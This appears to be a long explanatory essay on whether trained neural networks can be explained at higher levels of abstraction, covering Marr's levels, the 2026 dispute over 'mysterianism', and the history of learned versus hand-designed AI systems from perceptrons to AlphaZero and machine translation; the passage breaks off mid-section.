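# Can learned neural networks be understood at higher levels of abstraction? The record of connectionism and the example of the brain

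## What would it mean to understand a neural network at a higher level?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another, and together the weights determine what the program does with any input. A training procedure finds the weights through repeated small corrections against examples, so no person writes them. The networks behind current chatbots have billions of weights. Researchers disagree about how far, and in what terms, anyone can explain the resulting programs.

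A list of all its weights would describe a neural network completely, but hardly anyone could use it. A high-level description uses far fewer, broader terms, as when people say that an ordinary program "sorts the names, then removes duplicates." Two bodies of evidence bear on whether learned systems can be described this way. One is the history of artificial intelligence (AI), in which networks that learn overtook programs with hand-written rules. The other is the human brain, which is also largely a learned network and which people describe every day in terms of beliefs, memories and intentions.

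### How a network computes

A single unit does very little. It multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. (An activation is the value that a unit has while the network processes one input.) With incoming activations a₁ to aₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's own activation is

f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ).

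The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives a step function as one common choice of f. The unit's value is 1 if the sum passes a threshold, for example 0.65, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three units with activations 1, 0 and 1 feed into a fourth through weights of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2. The sum is 0.7, so the fourth unit switches on. If the second unit's activation rises to 1, its negative weight lowers the sum to −0.1 and the fourth unit switches off.

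Designers usually arrange the units in layers. Input units carry a description of the case, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and output units carry the answer. Between them are one or more layers of hidden units. The function f must be nonlinear, which means its graph has a step or a bend. If every unit just passed on its weighted sum, many layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

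A small task shows what the hidden units add. The output must be on when exactly one of two inputs, p and q, is on, and off otherwise. No single step unit can do this. Each input alone must switch the unit on, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so the threshold cannot be below zero. The sum of the two weights therefore also exceeds the threshold, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

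Two hidden units, A and B, can solve the problem in more than one way. In one wiring, A switches on when at least one input is on (weights 1 and 1, threshold 0.5), B switches on when both are on (weights 1 and 1, threshold 1.5), and the output unit switches on when A is on and B is off. In another, A switches on when only p is on (weights 1 and −1, threshold 0.5), B switches on when only q is on (weights −1 and 1, threshold 0.5), and the output unit switches on when either A or B is on. The two networks have the same number and kind of units and give the same answer to every input, but they work by different methods, so the same failure can cause different errors. If B stops switching on, the first network is wrong only when both inputs are on, while the second is wrong only when q alone is on.

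### How training sets the weights

A person can choose the weights for two inputs by hand. Connecting each of 100 input units to each of 100 output units takes 10,000 weights, so researchers automated the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual procedure. The weights start at random values. The computer presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired output, and adjusts every weight slightly to bring the two closer. It repeats this, often hundreds of thousands of times. If training goes well, the network also gives good answers to inputs that were not in the training examples.

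The "direction" comes from calculus. The designer defines a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For each weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight the opposite way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss.

This is gradient descent. For a simple output unit it reduces to the delta rule, in which the change to a weight equals the learning rate, times the gap between desired and actual activation, times the activation of the sending unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, a desired value of 1, an actual value of 0.3 and a sending unit at 0.5, the weight goes up by 0.035. Hidden units have no desired value, so the computer passes the error backwards through the layers and assigns each hidden unit its share, a step called backpropagation. It needs a smooth f, because a step function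 has no useful slope.

The designer thus chooses the architecture (how many units, in what arrangement), the training examples and the loss. For a large language model, a network trained on text, the main goal is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The designer does not choose how the trained network reaches its answers. In the small example above, both wirings have a loss of zero, so the goal does not favour either, and the random starting weights may decide which one training finds. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that practitioners understand and teach those lines. Training then produces millions of weights, and although all of them can be inspected, nobody could say from them how the network tells a cat from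 a dog.

### Two research programmes, and two meanings of "bottom-up"

Connectionism is the view, and the research programme, that intelligence arises from many simple connected units that learn. The rival view is that thinking is rule-governed work on symbols, roughly as a computer program works on strings of text, and its followers in AI tried to write the rules themselves. Philosophers often call this rival view classicism. Here it is called computationalism, although many philosophers use that word for any view of the mind as computation, which would include the views of most connectionists. A classical rule might take any sentence of the form "p and q" and return "p". A connectionist network has no such rule written in it, and whatever it has learned about "and" is spread over its weights.

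"Bottom-up" and "top-down" can describe either how someone builds a system or how someone studies one that already exists. People often say that connectionists work bottom-up and classicists top-down, meaning how they build systems. In a designed system, built top-down, people specified the parts and knew what each was for, while in a learned system, built bottom-up, training or evolution found the inner workings. Bottom-up study identifies a system's parts and assembles them into mechanisms, while top-down study starts from overall behaviour or broad patterns of activity, without tracing the parts first.

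The two distinctions are independent. An engineer who has lost the source code of a payroll program can study it bottom-up, instruction by instruction, even though its makers built it top-down. Psychologists have long studied the brain top-down, through reaction times and patterns of error. So the fact that networks come from the bottom up does not settle how anyone should explain them, or whether anyone can. *Reading Made-Up Minds* makes a related point about two claims that people tend to confuse. Nobody can write a large network's weights by hand, and perhaps nobody ever will, but the claim that nobody can understand the weights once they exist needs its own evidence. Engineers who lack an ordinary program's source code use a decompiler to recover readable code from machine code.

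### Marr's three levels

The usual answer to what a higher-level account would describe comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) complained that physiologists had learned much about single neurons but little about what the circuits meant. He compared this with the study of heat, where physicists describe a thermodynamic effect at its own level, without writing a wave equation for every particle, and then try to show that this description agrees in principle with the description of the particles. Marr listed four levels for a system that processes information, but the version now in general use has three. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these three to networks. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what would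 count as an ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure the system uses to reach its answer. The implementation level covers the physical or numerical machinery.

A chess program can be described at three levels. At the computational level, it receives a position and returns a move, and a good move is one that helps it win. At the algorithmic level, it might examine every line of play three moves deep, score each final position by counting pieces, and pick the move with the best score. At the implementation level, it is machine code on a certain chip.

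Suppose someone has bet money on beating the chess program. It would help them to know how many moves ahead the program searches. An opponent who knows that the search stops before the fourth move can offer a piece as bait, with the punishment on the fourth move, and the program will take it. Knowing that the program plays chess wouldn't help, because every chess program does, and neither would knowing the make of the chip, because the same chip could run a quite different program. If the program relied on a table of memorised positions, the best plan would be to play odd moves early to reach positions outside the table. The two programs call for different preparation even though they have the same goal and could run on the same hardware.

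The lower level determines the middle one, so a patient reader could in principle work out the search depth from the machine code. But a person with a printout of the code does not yet know the depth, and a high-level description would save others the work of finding it. The levels are also only loosely related, as Marr showed with the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies. An engineer will use a different algorithm for it with fast digital memory and adders than with a laser and photographic plates, but the mathematical theory of what both compute is the same.

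For a trained network, the outer levels look well known. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that the hardware follows simple rules, the architecture is a defined series of matrix multiplications (weighted sums carried out in bulk), and people specify the training goal. Researchers still fail to predict many capabilities of language models from the goal, the data and the architecture. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call it a trivial use of Marr's scheme to say that the matrix multiplications are the algorithm and so nothing is missing. If the representation is "a vector" and the algorithm is "run the network forward", the description fits every network of that design, whatever it has learned, just as "it executes instructions" fits every chess program.

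The top level is still useful by itself. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who reasoned from the training goal alone that a system built to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency ought not to matter. They tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by asking it to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. In a simple decoding task, its accuracy was 51% for likely sentences and 13% for unlikely strings of words. They found these weaknesses without looking at the model's weights. But the training goal did not show what steps GPT-4 uses to count, or why it succeeds as often as it does.

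Marr called the top level "computational", which causes some confusion because his use of the word has nothing to do with computationalism. A connectionist can give a computational-level account of a network without assuming that the network contains any symbols or rules. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, calls this level the "behavioural level", which avoids the confusion.

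### The dispute of 2026

In May 2026, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) rejected the idea that anything important is missing from our understanding of neural networks. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, they call this idea mysterianism, after the philosophical doctrine that people cannot understand the human mind, and say that applying it to engineered systems is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that people know the mechanism of a neural network because they designed and built it, and also know what it is for and which mathematical function its makers want it to approximate. They add that unpredictable behaviour doesn't show a lack of understanding, because experts understand pendulums and databases, which also behave in ways they cannot predict or control. In their view, people who claim not to understand neural networks are using "understanding"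 loosely, in a way that helps to sell AI by mystifying it.

Yarkoni made a similar complaint in an earlier workshop talk, *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, calling the "mysterian" view of learned representations surprising and troubling. Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, takes the more moderate view that networks are not literally black boxes, since their builders know so much about the internal architecture.

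A computer scientist who published a reply to the preprint accepted nearly all of its premises. The computer scientist agreed that people know the goal and the arithmetic, but argued that these are Marr's top and bottom levels and that the algorithms in between remain largely unknown. The two sides therefore mean different things by "understanding" a network. Guest and colleagues mean knowing how people constructed it, what purpose it serves and what mapping from inputs to outputs they trained it toward. The computer scientist means knowing which procedure training has put into the weights. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, since someone can understand part of how a chess program works without having discovered its search depth.

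Understanding a network's units is not enough to understand the network, because their arrangement also matters. A supporter of the preprint could object that one unit does about as much as a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Statisticians understand that formula, so why should a million copies of it be hard to understand? In the two-input task, one unit cannot perform the task but three can, and fully understanding one unit does not reveal which of the two wirings a given network contains. In a large network, the number of possible arrangements is enormous.

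Also, the function people claim to know is the one they want the network to compute, and they know it mainly through examples. The function the network does compute may match it on those examples and differ elsewhere, as GPT-4's did between 30 and 29. Guest and colleagues could accept this and still fairly say that a faulty approximation is no mystery. They are right that not knowing the algorithm doesn't support claims about machine minds beyond human comprehension. Their sense of "understand" is also legitimate, and it settles the question quickly. But understanding a network in that sense would not help the person who bet on the chess game, or a hospital that wants to know when a diagnostic network will fail.

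The reply shows that people are missing something, but it does not show that a person could grasp what is missing. A network's method might be a vast collection of special cases with no shorter summary. Lillicrap and Kording took this possibility seriously, and nothing in Marr's scheme rules it out.

### Four tests of a useful description

Whether neural networks have useful high-level descriptions is an empirical question, so we need a standard for judging the evidence. A useful description should be much shorter than the system it describes, predict new cases, predict the effects of intervening in the system, and specify where it stops holding.

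Lillicrap and Kording treat a short description as a condition of understanding, at least of the understanding people have achieved so far. Their example is noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. But shortness is not enough, because a description as short as "It recognises cats" only repeats what everyone has already seen the network do.

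An explanation should therefore be tested on new cases. McCoy's account of language models does well by this standard because it led to a prediction about rare answers that an experiment could have refuted. An explanation fitted to known behaviour has not yet been tested in this way, however natural it sounds.

A description can correctly predict a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network computes them. The two small networks described earlier give the same output for every input, so their outputs alone cannot show which wiring is which, but switching off unit B would. A description of how a network works should therefore also predict the effect of changing a part. Researchers have formalized this requirement as causal abstraction.

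The last requirement is that a high-level account of a network state the conditions under which it holds. Advocates of such accounts, for brains as well as networks, often cite temperature and pressure, which describe a gas well. Lillicrap and Kording reply that these descriptions work because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Conditions matter for networks too. "It looks three moves ahead" may be true of a chess program in quiet positions but false in the middle of an exchange. Many programs search further while captures are still possible, so an opponent who knows only the general rule will misjudge where to set a trap.

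## How have learned systems fared against designed ones?

For roughly the first fifty years of AI research, designed systems usually beat learned ones. Learned systems then overtook them in one field after another, beginning with speech and images and reaching translation and chess before the end of the 2010s. Supporters of each approach have at some time treated the record as proof that the other could not work, so the details of the contests matter.

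### The perceptron and its critics

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1957. It had a set of inputs and a single output unit, and whenever it classified an example wrongly, the training procedure nudged the weights towards the right answer. A perceptron like this can learn a task only if some weighted sum of the inputs and some threshold separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. It therefore cannot learn the two-input task described earlier, called exclusive-or (XOR).

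In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what these networks can and cannot do. *One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) gives an example. A small one-layer perceptron easily tells triangles from squares, but only a very large network can learn to tell whether a picture shows one connected object or several. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert later wrote that it had shown much less, since the limits applied to one-layer networks, and he granted that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the approach. He also admitted to some hostility towards work that he and Minsky thought was wasting research money, though more than half the book described what perceptrons could do.

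Papert's account also bears on how hard networks are to understand. He and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for many years and knew exactly how they were built, but they sometimes needed years to prove or refute one of their own intuitions about what a perceptron could compute.

Interest in networks also faded for reasons other than the book. Minsky (1990) recalled in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* that symbolic programs improved so fast in the 1960s that they outclassed networks, which also needed more computing power and memory than anyone had. Researchers also had no good way to train hidden units. Paul Werbos described one, backpropagation, in 1974, 17 years after the perceptron, but few people noticed.

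### Expert systems and Cyc

The best-known AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which applied if-then rules that engineers drew from long interviews with specialists. MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to choose antibiotics for serious infections. In a blind comparison published in 1979, outside experts gave its prescriptions an acceptability rating of 65%, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford specialists. MYCIN could also list the rules behind any recommendation, so a doctor who disagreed could find the rule responsible.

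These programs did badly outside the narrow fields people had written them for. Minsky argued that engineers could build robots that assembled intricate machinery but none that helped with housework because a factory keeps conditions constant, while everyday life is too varied for precise definitions. A rule that looks general in a small domain has more and more exceptions as the domain widens.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense in logical form. Over the following decades his staff entered millions of statements by hand, but Cyc never became the general reasoner he had hoped for. People often cite it as the decisive failure of designed AI, but Jed Harris said in a 2008 blog comment that Cyc and similar efforts had always been a minor part of the field in money, staff and results. If so, Cyc's failure is weaker evidence against designed AI than people suppose,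 because the field never put its main effort into that approach.

### The revival of 1986 and the lean years

Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing* and made backpropagation widely known. In one experiment, they trained a small network with hidden units on XOR, which a programmer could have written in one line. The network succeeded after 2,232 training cycles, and Papert remarked that one could be impressed either that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

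Other results were harder to dismiss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1986 network that learned the past tenses of 460 English verbs in about 200 rounds of training. It learned patterns among irregular verbs, such as "blew" and "flew", and for a while it produced errors like "broked", as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that it did poorly on some regular verbs it had not seen, which anyone who knew the rule "add -ed" would get right. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman trained a network on sentences made from 23 words, and it learned which words could grammatically come next, even after nested clauses like "dogs that chase cats". Gary Marcus objected that it could not do this for sentences with new words. In both disputes the critics accepted that the network had learned something but denied that it had learned a rule.

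In 1990 Minsky judged that networks were good at recognising patterns and retrieving knowledge, but far worse at parsing sentences, pursuing goals and analysing causes. He thought their simple, uniform structure prevented them from keeping track of several things at once. Language models now routinely parse long nested sentences, so his list of weaknesses is out of date, although their architectures are much more elaborate than those he was judging.

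Through the 1990s and 2000s networks had a few commercial uses, such as reading the digits on bank cheques, but most researchers preferred other methods. In 2008 Harris recalled the recent enthusiasm for support vector machines, which also learn from examples, by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. The methods researchers preferred to networks were therefore often learned systems too. Much of the field had moved from writing rules to fitting statistical models to data well before networks became popular again.

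### Image recognition

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest in labelling photographs. Entrants received about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Their programs could make five guesses for each test picture, and it counted as an error if all five were wrong. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won with 15.3%, and the runner-up had 26.2%.

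In the leading rival systems, people had designed the first stage, which summarised how brightness changed around many points in the picture, and a training procedure then fitted a classifier to those summaries. AlexNet learned every stage from the raw pixels. It had about 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

AlexNet's designers still built in some knowledge about pictures. They used a convolutional architecture, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, so a detector that works in one part of the picture works everywhere. The 15.3% error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images. One network alone had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily. By 2015 the winning networks had an error rate below 4%.

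### Chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. It examined about 200 million positions a second on special chips, and at the end of each line of play it scored the position with an evaluation function, which was in essence a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Each f was a feature of the position, such as the king's safety or the placement of a rook, and each w was the weight given to that feature. The formula resembles the sum inside a unit of a neural network, but people chose the roughly 8,000 features and knew what each one meant. They set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

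DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared in 2017, began with only the rules of the game. Its network takes in a position and returns a probability p for each legal move and a value v, its estimate of the result. To choose a move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations. It spends most of its effort on moves that the network rates highly, and this search yields a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with a result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

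(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pushes the network's estimate towards the actual result and the second pushes its first impression of a position towards what the search found. The improved network then guides the next games, which provide better training examples.

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program of the time. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) reports that AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Critics complained that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, which had a fixed minute for each move and little memory. DeepMind responded in 2018 with 1,000 games at tournament time limits, and AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

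*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 80,000, a nearly 900-fold difference. AlphaZero's advantage must have come from judging which positions to look at, and how good they were, far better than Stockfish's hand-written formula did. Chess players admired its mixture of aggression and patience, and some grandmasters began to push the pawn at the edge of the board more often, as AlphaZero did. They could describe its style and learn from it without knowing anything about its weights, although they were describing how it played and not how it chose its moves.

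The same design also mastered shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, notes that programs written for one game had worked well in chess and shogi, and that AlphaZero was the first to be both general and strong. In Go, however, nobody had found hand-written rules of thumb that judged positions well, so there was no strong designed program for the learned system to displace.

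In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and in 2024 they released a version without the hand-written evaluation. The first network was trained on positions that the old Stockfish had scored, so the learned evaluation derived partly from the designed one. Stockfish still uses a conventional, hand-written search algorithm, which looks ahead and skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move.

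### Translation

In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences with six grammar rules and a vocabulary of 250 words. Later progress disappointed the sponsors. A committee reporting to the US government concluded in 1966 that human translators were cheaper and better, and funding fell. Companies kept building rule-based systems, but each language pair needed its own dictionaries, grammar rules and lists of exceptions.

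From the late 1980s a group at IBM replaced the rules with statistics from texts that existed in two languages, such as the records of the Canadian parliament. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e that maximised

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor measures how likely e is as a piece of English, and the second how likely f is as a French version of it. The program estimated both by counting, so its builders did not need to be experts in French. People could still read its tables to see why it chose one phrase over another.

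Google Translate used another company's rule-based system for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system. In 2016 it began switching to neural networks, and Google reported about 60% fewer errors on several major language pairs. Large language models, though trained mainly to predict text, then overtook many networks built specifically for translation. In the field's 2024 annual comparison, general language models were among the best systems for most of the language pairs tested.

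In *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, McClelland treats translation as evidence against the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that thinking consists of applying rules to structured symbols. McClelland notes that networks translate well even though nobody has given them such rules. This refutes the claim that a good translator needs hand-written rules. But training may have produced something like rules inside the network, and nobody can tell whether it has from the quality of the translations.

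### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the kind of learning from reward that AlphaZero uses, drew the best-known generalisation from this history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use growing computing power far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, researchers build in what they know because it helps at once and is satisfying, but later their progress levels off and someone overtakes them with a simpler method and much more computation. Besides games and vision, he cites a speech recognition contest of the 1970s in which statistical models beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

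Sutton credits two methods, learning and search, though people often cite the essay as saying that learned systems beat designed ones. He counts Deep Blue as a victory for search, and learning played little part in it. People write search algorithms and fully understand them, so Deep Blue supports Sutton's lesson but is also evidence in favour of designed systems. It also contained thousands of features that chess experts had helped choose, which Sutton does not mention.

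Sutton selected the examples, and all of them are successes. A fair test would also include general methods that used a lot of computation and achieved little. Evolving computer programs by random mutation is as general as gradient descent and can use any amount of computing power, but it has had much less success. Researchers therefore can't use the lesson to decide which general method to back.

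### How much was due to computing power and data?

Most of AlexNet's techniques were more than twenty years old in 2012. Researchers had trained convolutional networks by backpropagation in the 1980s, when even a modest network could take days or weeks to train. Graphics cards and a huge set of labelled pictures later became available, and AlexNet's designers added some useful refinements. The runner-up had the same 1.2 million pictures and did no better than the previous year's winner, so data alone cannot explain AlexNet's result. The learned system could improve with more pictures and computation, while the partly designed runner-up had stopped improving.

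AlphaZero shows how much data and computation a learned system can need. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that its training took about nine hours and 44 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play that many. Training took only nine hours because DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. One such chip would have needed about five years.

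The outcome of these contests depended on when they took place. With the computers of 1970 or 1990, writing knowledge in by hand was often the better use of effort, and it may still be where examples are scarce. The record since 2012 shows that learning makes better use of abundant computation than hand-written knowledge does. It leaves open whether learning is the most efficient method, and whether people who understood a task well enough could have designed something as good.

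### Designed systems that still lead

In some fields, learned systems have not replaced designed ones. A logic solver takes a formula made of yes-or-no variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Chip makers use such solvers to look for design faults. In 2016 three mathematicians used one to settle a long-standing problem about whole numbers, and the proof filled 200 terabytes. The mathematicians understood every step the solver could take, but no person could read the proof. So even when people understand every part of a designed system, its output can be too large for anyone to follow.

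A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. Its core is small enough for experts to inspect, and it can check proofs from any source, including a neural network. In DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, a network proposed steps and a checker called Lean rejected the invalid ones. Anyone who trusts Lean can therefore trust the resulting proofs without understanding the network that found them. Together with a second system for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

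Many leading systems combine learned and designed parts. AlphaZero and Stockfish each use a neural network to evaluate positions within a human-designed search procedure, and language models call on calculators, databases and ordinary code. Minsky argued in 1990 that asking which approach was best was "simply a wrong question", and that the strengths of each could make up for the weaknesses of the other. The success of such combinations supports his view, though the learned parts now handle much more of the task than he expected.

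### Arguing from a track record

A researcher who judged by results alone would have given up on networks in 1975, and again in 2005. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, criticised this kind of reasoning in a 2008 blog post. He objected to promoting networks on the grounds that logical AI had failed and so bottom-up methods were the answer. "Ten thousand failures don't tell you what will work," he wrote, since there are far more than two ways to build an AI. He added that networks had themselves failed to produce real AI for 30 years, but wrote, "I don't think this particular raw fact licenses any conclusions in particular." He expected traditional logical AI to fail, but said he concluded this from his own view of intelligence, not from its past failures.

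Yudkowsky was right about the inference. A failure counts against a method only under the conditions in which people tried it. The networks of the 1980s were tiny (the XOR network had a handful of units, while AlexNet had 650,000), so their failure was poor evidence about large networks. Likewise, the successes since 2012 don't prove that networks will master every task.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said he used to doubt that stacking more layers of transformers, the network design behind current language models, would lead all the way to general intelligence. He said GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected from this approach, and agreed when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong.

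People still dispute what he claimed in 2008. Critics point out that he wrote "I'm no fan of neurons" under the same post, and that elsewhere he listed running advanced network algorithms on powerful computers among the ways people persuade themselves that they can build an AI without understanding intelligence. They say he confidently dismissed the approach that later succeeded. His defenders answer that he never said networks could not work, and that he was attacking the bad argument that a machine will be intelligent because it resembles a brain in one respect. His tone was dismissive, as the critics say, but he did not flatly predict that networks would fail. When someone praised networks for solving problems in ways that nobody understood, he replied that not knowing how your AI works is bad, and both sides can cite that reply.

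An article in Communications of the ACM recalls a similar, earlier prediction that people who relied on methods such as neural networks might build "some kind of an AI" without understanding how it worked. The article treats this prediction as fulfilled and calls today's deep networks "utterly unexplainable". The contests in images, chess and translation measured only errors and wins, so they confirm that such methods can produce some kind of AI but don't test whether people understand how it works.

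## Could intelligence have been designed from understood parts, and would the result be clearer?

Learned systems won most of those contests, but that doesn't mean they had to win. Many people who worry about AI safety often call the weights of today's networks "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a rectangular table of numbers). They wish researchers had held out for a designed system, even a slower one, because its builders would have understood it. That wish makes sense only if people could have designed general intelligence (the ability to handle many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones) and if the design would have been easier to understand than a learned network.

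### The case that nothing clearer was available

A blogger disputed both points in a 2023 essay that people on AI safety forums still cite. The blogger first argued that general intelligence probably needs a huge number of simple connected units, because every intelligent animal has them and engineers had found no other way in decades of trying. They accepted that this was not proof, but challenged anyone unconvinced to say what their own view predicted.

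The blogger then argued that networks made of matrices are the easiest to inspect of all the kinds known to work. The neurons in a brain fire at irregular moments and the timing matters, so an observer has to track when things happen as well as what happens. If engineers built artificial neurons out of physical components, even reading the strength of one connection could take a lot of work. In an ordinary artificial network, the layers compute in a fixed order, and anyone who has the file can read every weight, or change one and run the network again.

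The blogger's last premise was that learned networks are hard to understand because of their subject matter. People write about everything, so a program that predicts their writing well has to represent nearly everything. The blogger inferred that any other kind of program that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would also be hard to understand. In support, the blogger noted that researchers had fully decoded some small networks, had found single units in a larger one that responded to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The blogger concluded that a much clearer alternative probably does not exist, and that hoping for one distracts people from studying the networks they have.

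Readers objected to every step. Evolution works through small changes, each of which must leave a working animal, so the lack of rule-based animals may show only what evolution could reach. One reader noted that no animal has wheels, because a living body must keep its moving parts connected, yet engineers find wheels very useful. Another doubted that brain-like networks would be harder to inspect, because nobody has had a working artificial one to practise on and a good description might leave out the irregular timing. An interpretability researcher agreed that clearer alternatives were unlikely, but said networks were hard to understand partly because of what goes on inside them, including the use of the same units for several unrelated things.

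This last objection exposes a gap in the essay's choice between blaming the matrices and blaming the subject matter. The matrices are probably not to blame. David Lindner and colleagues built a tool called Tracr that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, and anyone who has the program knows what those weights do. But training might arrange the weights in a more tangled way than the subject requires. If so, a clearer system for the same subject could exist, and it might even be a network.

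The blogger also compared today's critics to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, in which Kepler soon found his laws of planetary motion. A reader replied that engineers choose how to build an AI, unlike astronomers, who cannot choose how planets move. Brahe's tables also recorded planetary motion, which follows short laws, whereas a network's weights are just one way of producing intelligent behaviour. The comparison is a good reason to keep studying networks, but not a reason to think they were the only way to build an AI.

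### The dispute over "mind engineering"

The wish for a designed mind came up again in 2026, in the comments under *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, an essay about the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The essay's prologue describes imaginary masters of "mind engineering" who understand what every part of the human brain does and can write code that does the same work. One commenter objected at length that there was no such code to find.

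The commenter's main argument came from the last lecture of Allen Newell, a pioneer of symbolic AI. Suppose someone asks a robot to go downstairs and fetch a jug of milk from the fridge. A rule-based planner can do this if it starts with symbols for the stairs, the fridge door and the jug. But the robot starts with a grid of brightness values from a camera. Even perfect planning rules are useless until something turns that grid into symbols, and nobody has managed to write rules that do this in any ordinary house. People fetch milk every day, so some procedure for it exists, and the commenter went too far in thinking the task impossible even in principle.

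The commenter also argued that a designed mind would be enormous, using office software as an example. By the commenter's rough figures, the typesetting program TeX has between 15,000 and 150,000 lines of code, while Microsoft Windows and Office together have about 400 million. TeX is short because its users have to learn its rules. Word lets people put a table or a picture almost anywhere they could on paper, so its code must handle every combination. A system that had to handle whatever the world contains would be more like Word.

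But a long program can still be clear. Another participant replied that Word's programmers reuse a modest number of familiar structures throughout the code, and that most of the odd details matter in only one place. Someone who wants to change how footnotes work can ignore nearly everything else. Nobody can yet work on an arbitrary part of a large language model that way, so the comparison with Word makes designing intelligence from understood parts look laborious but still attractive.

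### If people can decode a network, could they have written it?

One reply to the 2023 essay accused the blogger of self-contradiction. Interpretability researchers try to recover, from the weights, the procedure that a network follows. If they can succeed, that procedure can be expressed as a high-level program, which a programmer could in principle have written directly. Someone who expects interpretability to work should therefore accept that intelligence could have been designed. According to this critic, learning is the better method only when the builder knows what a program should do but not how. Evolution works without any knowledge of how things should work, so the critic found it unsurprising that it produced brains.

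The blogger answered that intelligence more or less means adapting to unfamiliar situations, and that the critic's exception therefore covers the whole subject. This answer confuses understanding how a system works with building knowledge of its tasks into it. The people who wrote gradient descent knew exactly how it worked, although the networks it trains start with no information about their tasks. A designer might likewise understand every part of a machine that later encounters situations nobody foresaw. What the machine learned would still need explaining unless the designer had also chosen a clear form for storing it.

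Another participant argued that design was workable but slower, because it takes more mastery, and that people abandon it when learning gets results first. In chess, the participant said, hand-written formulas for judging positions worked well and might have kept improving if networks had not replaced them. Deep Blue showed that such formulas could work well in chess, but a chess program receives a complete description of the board, so its designers never faced the problem of the milk jug.

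### Existing and being findable

The blogger's better answer was that a program may exist but be impossible to find in a reasonable time except by training a network and converting the result. The blogger's example was a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

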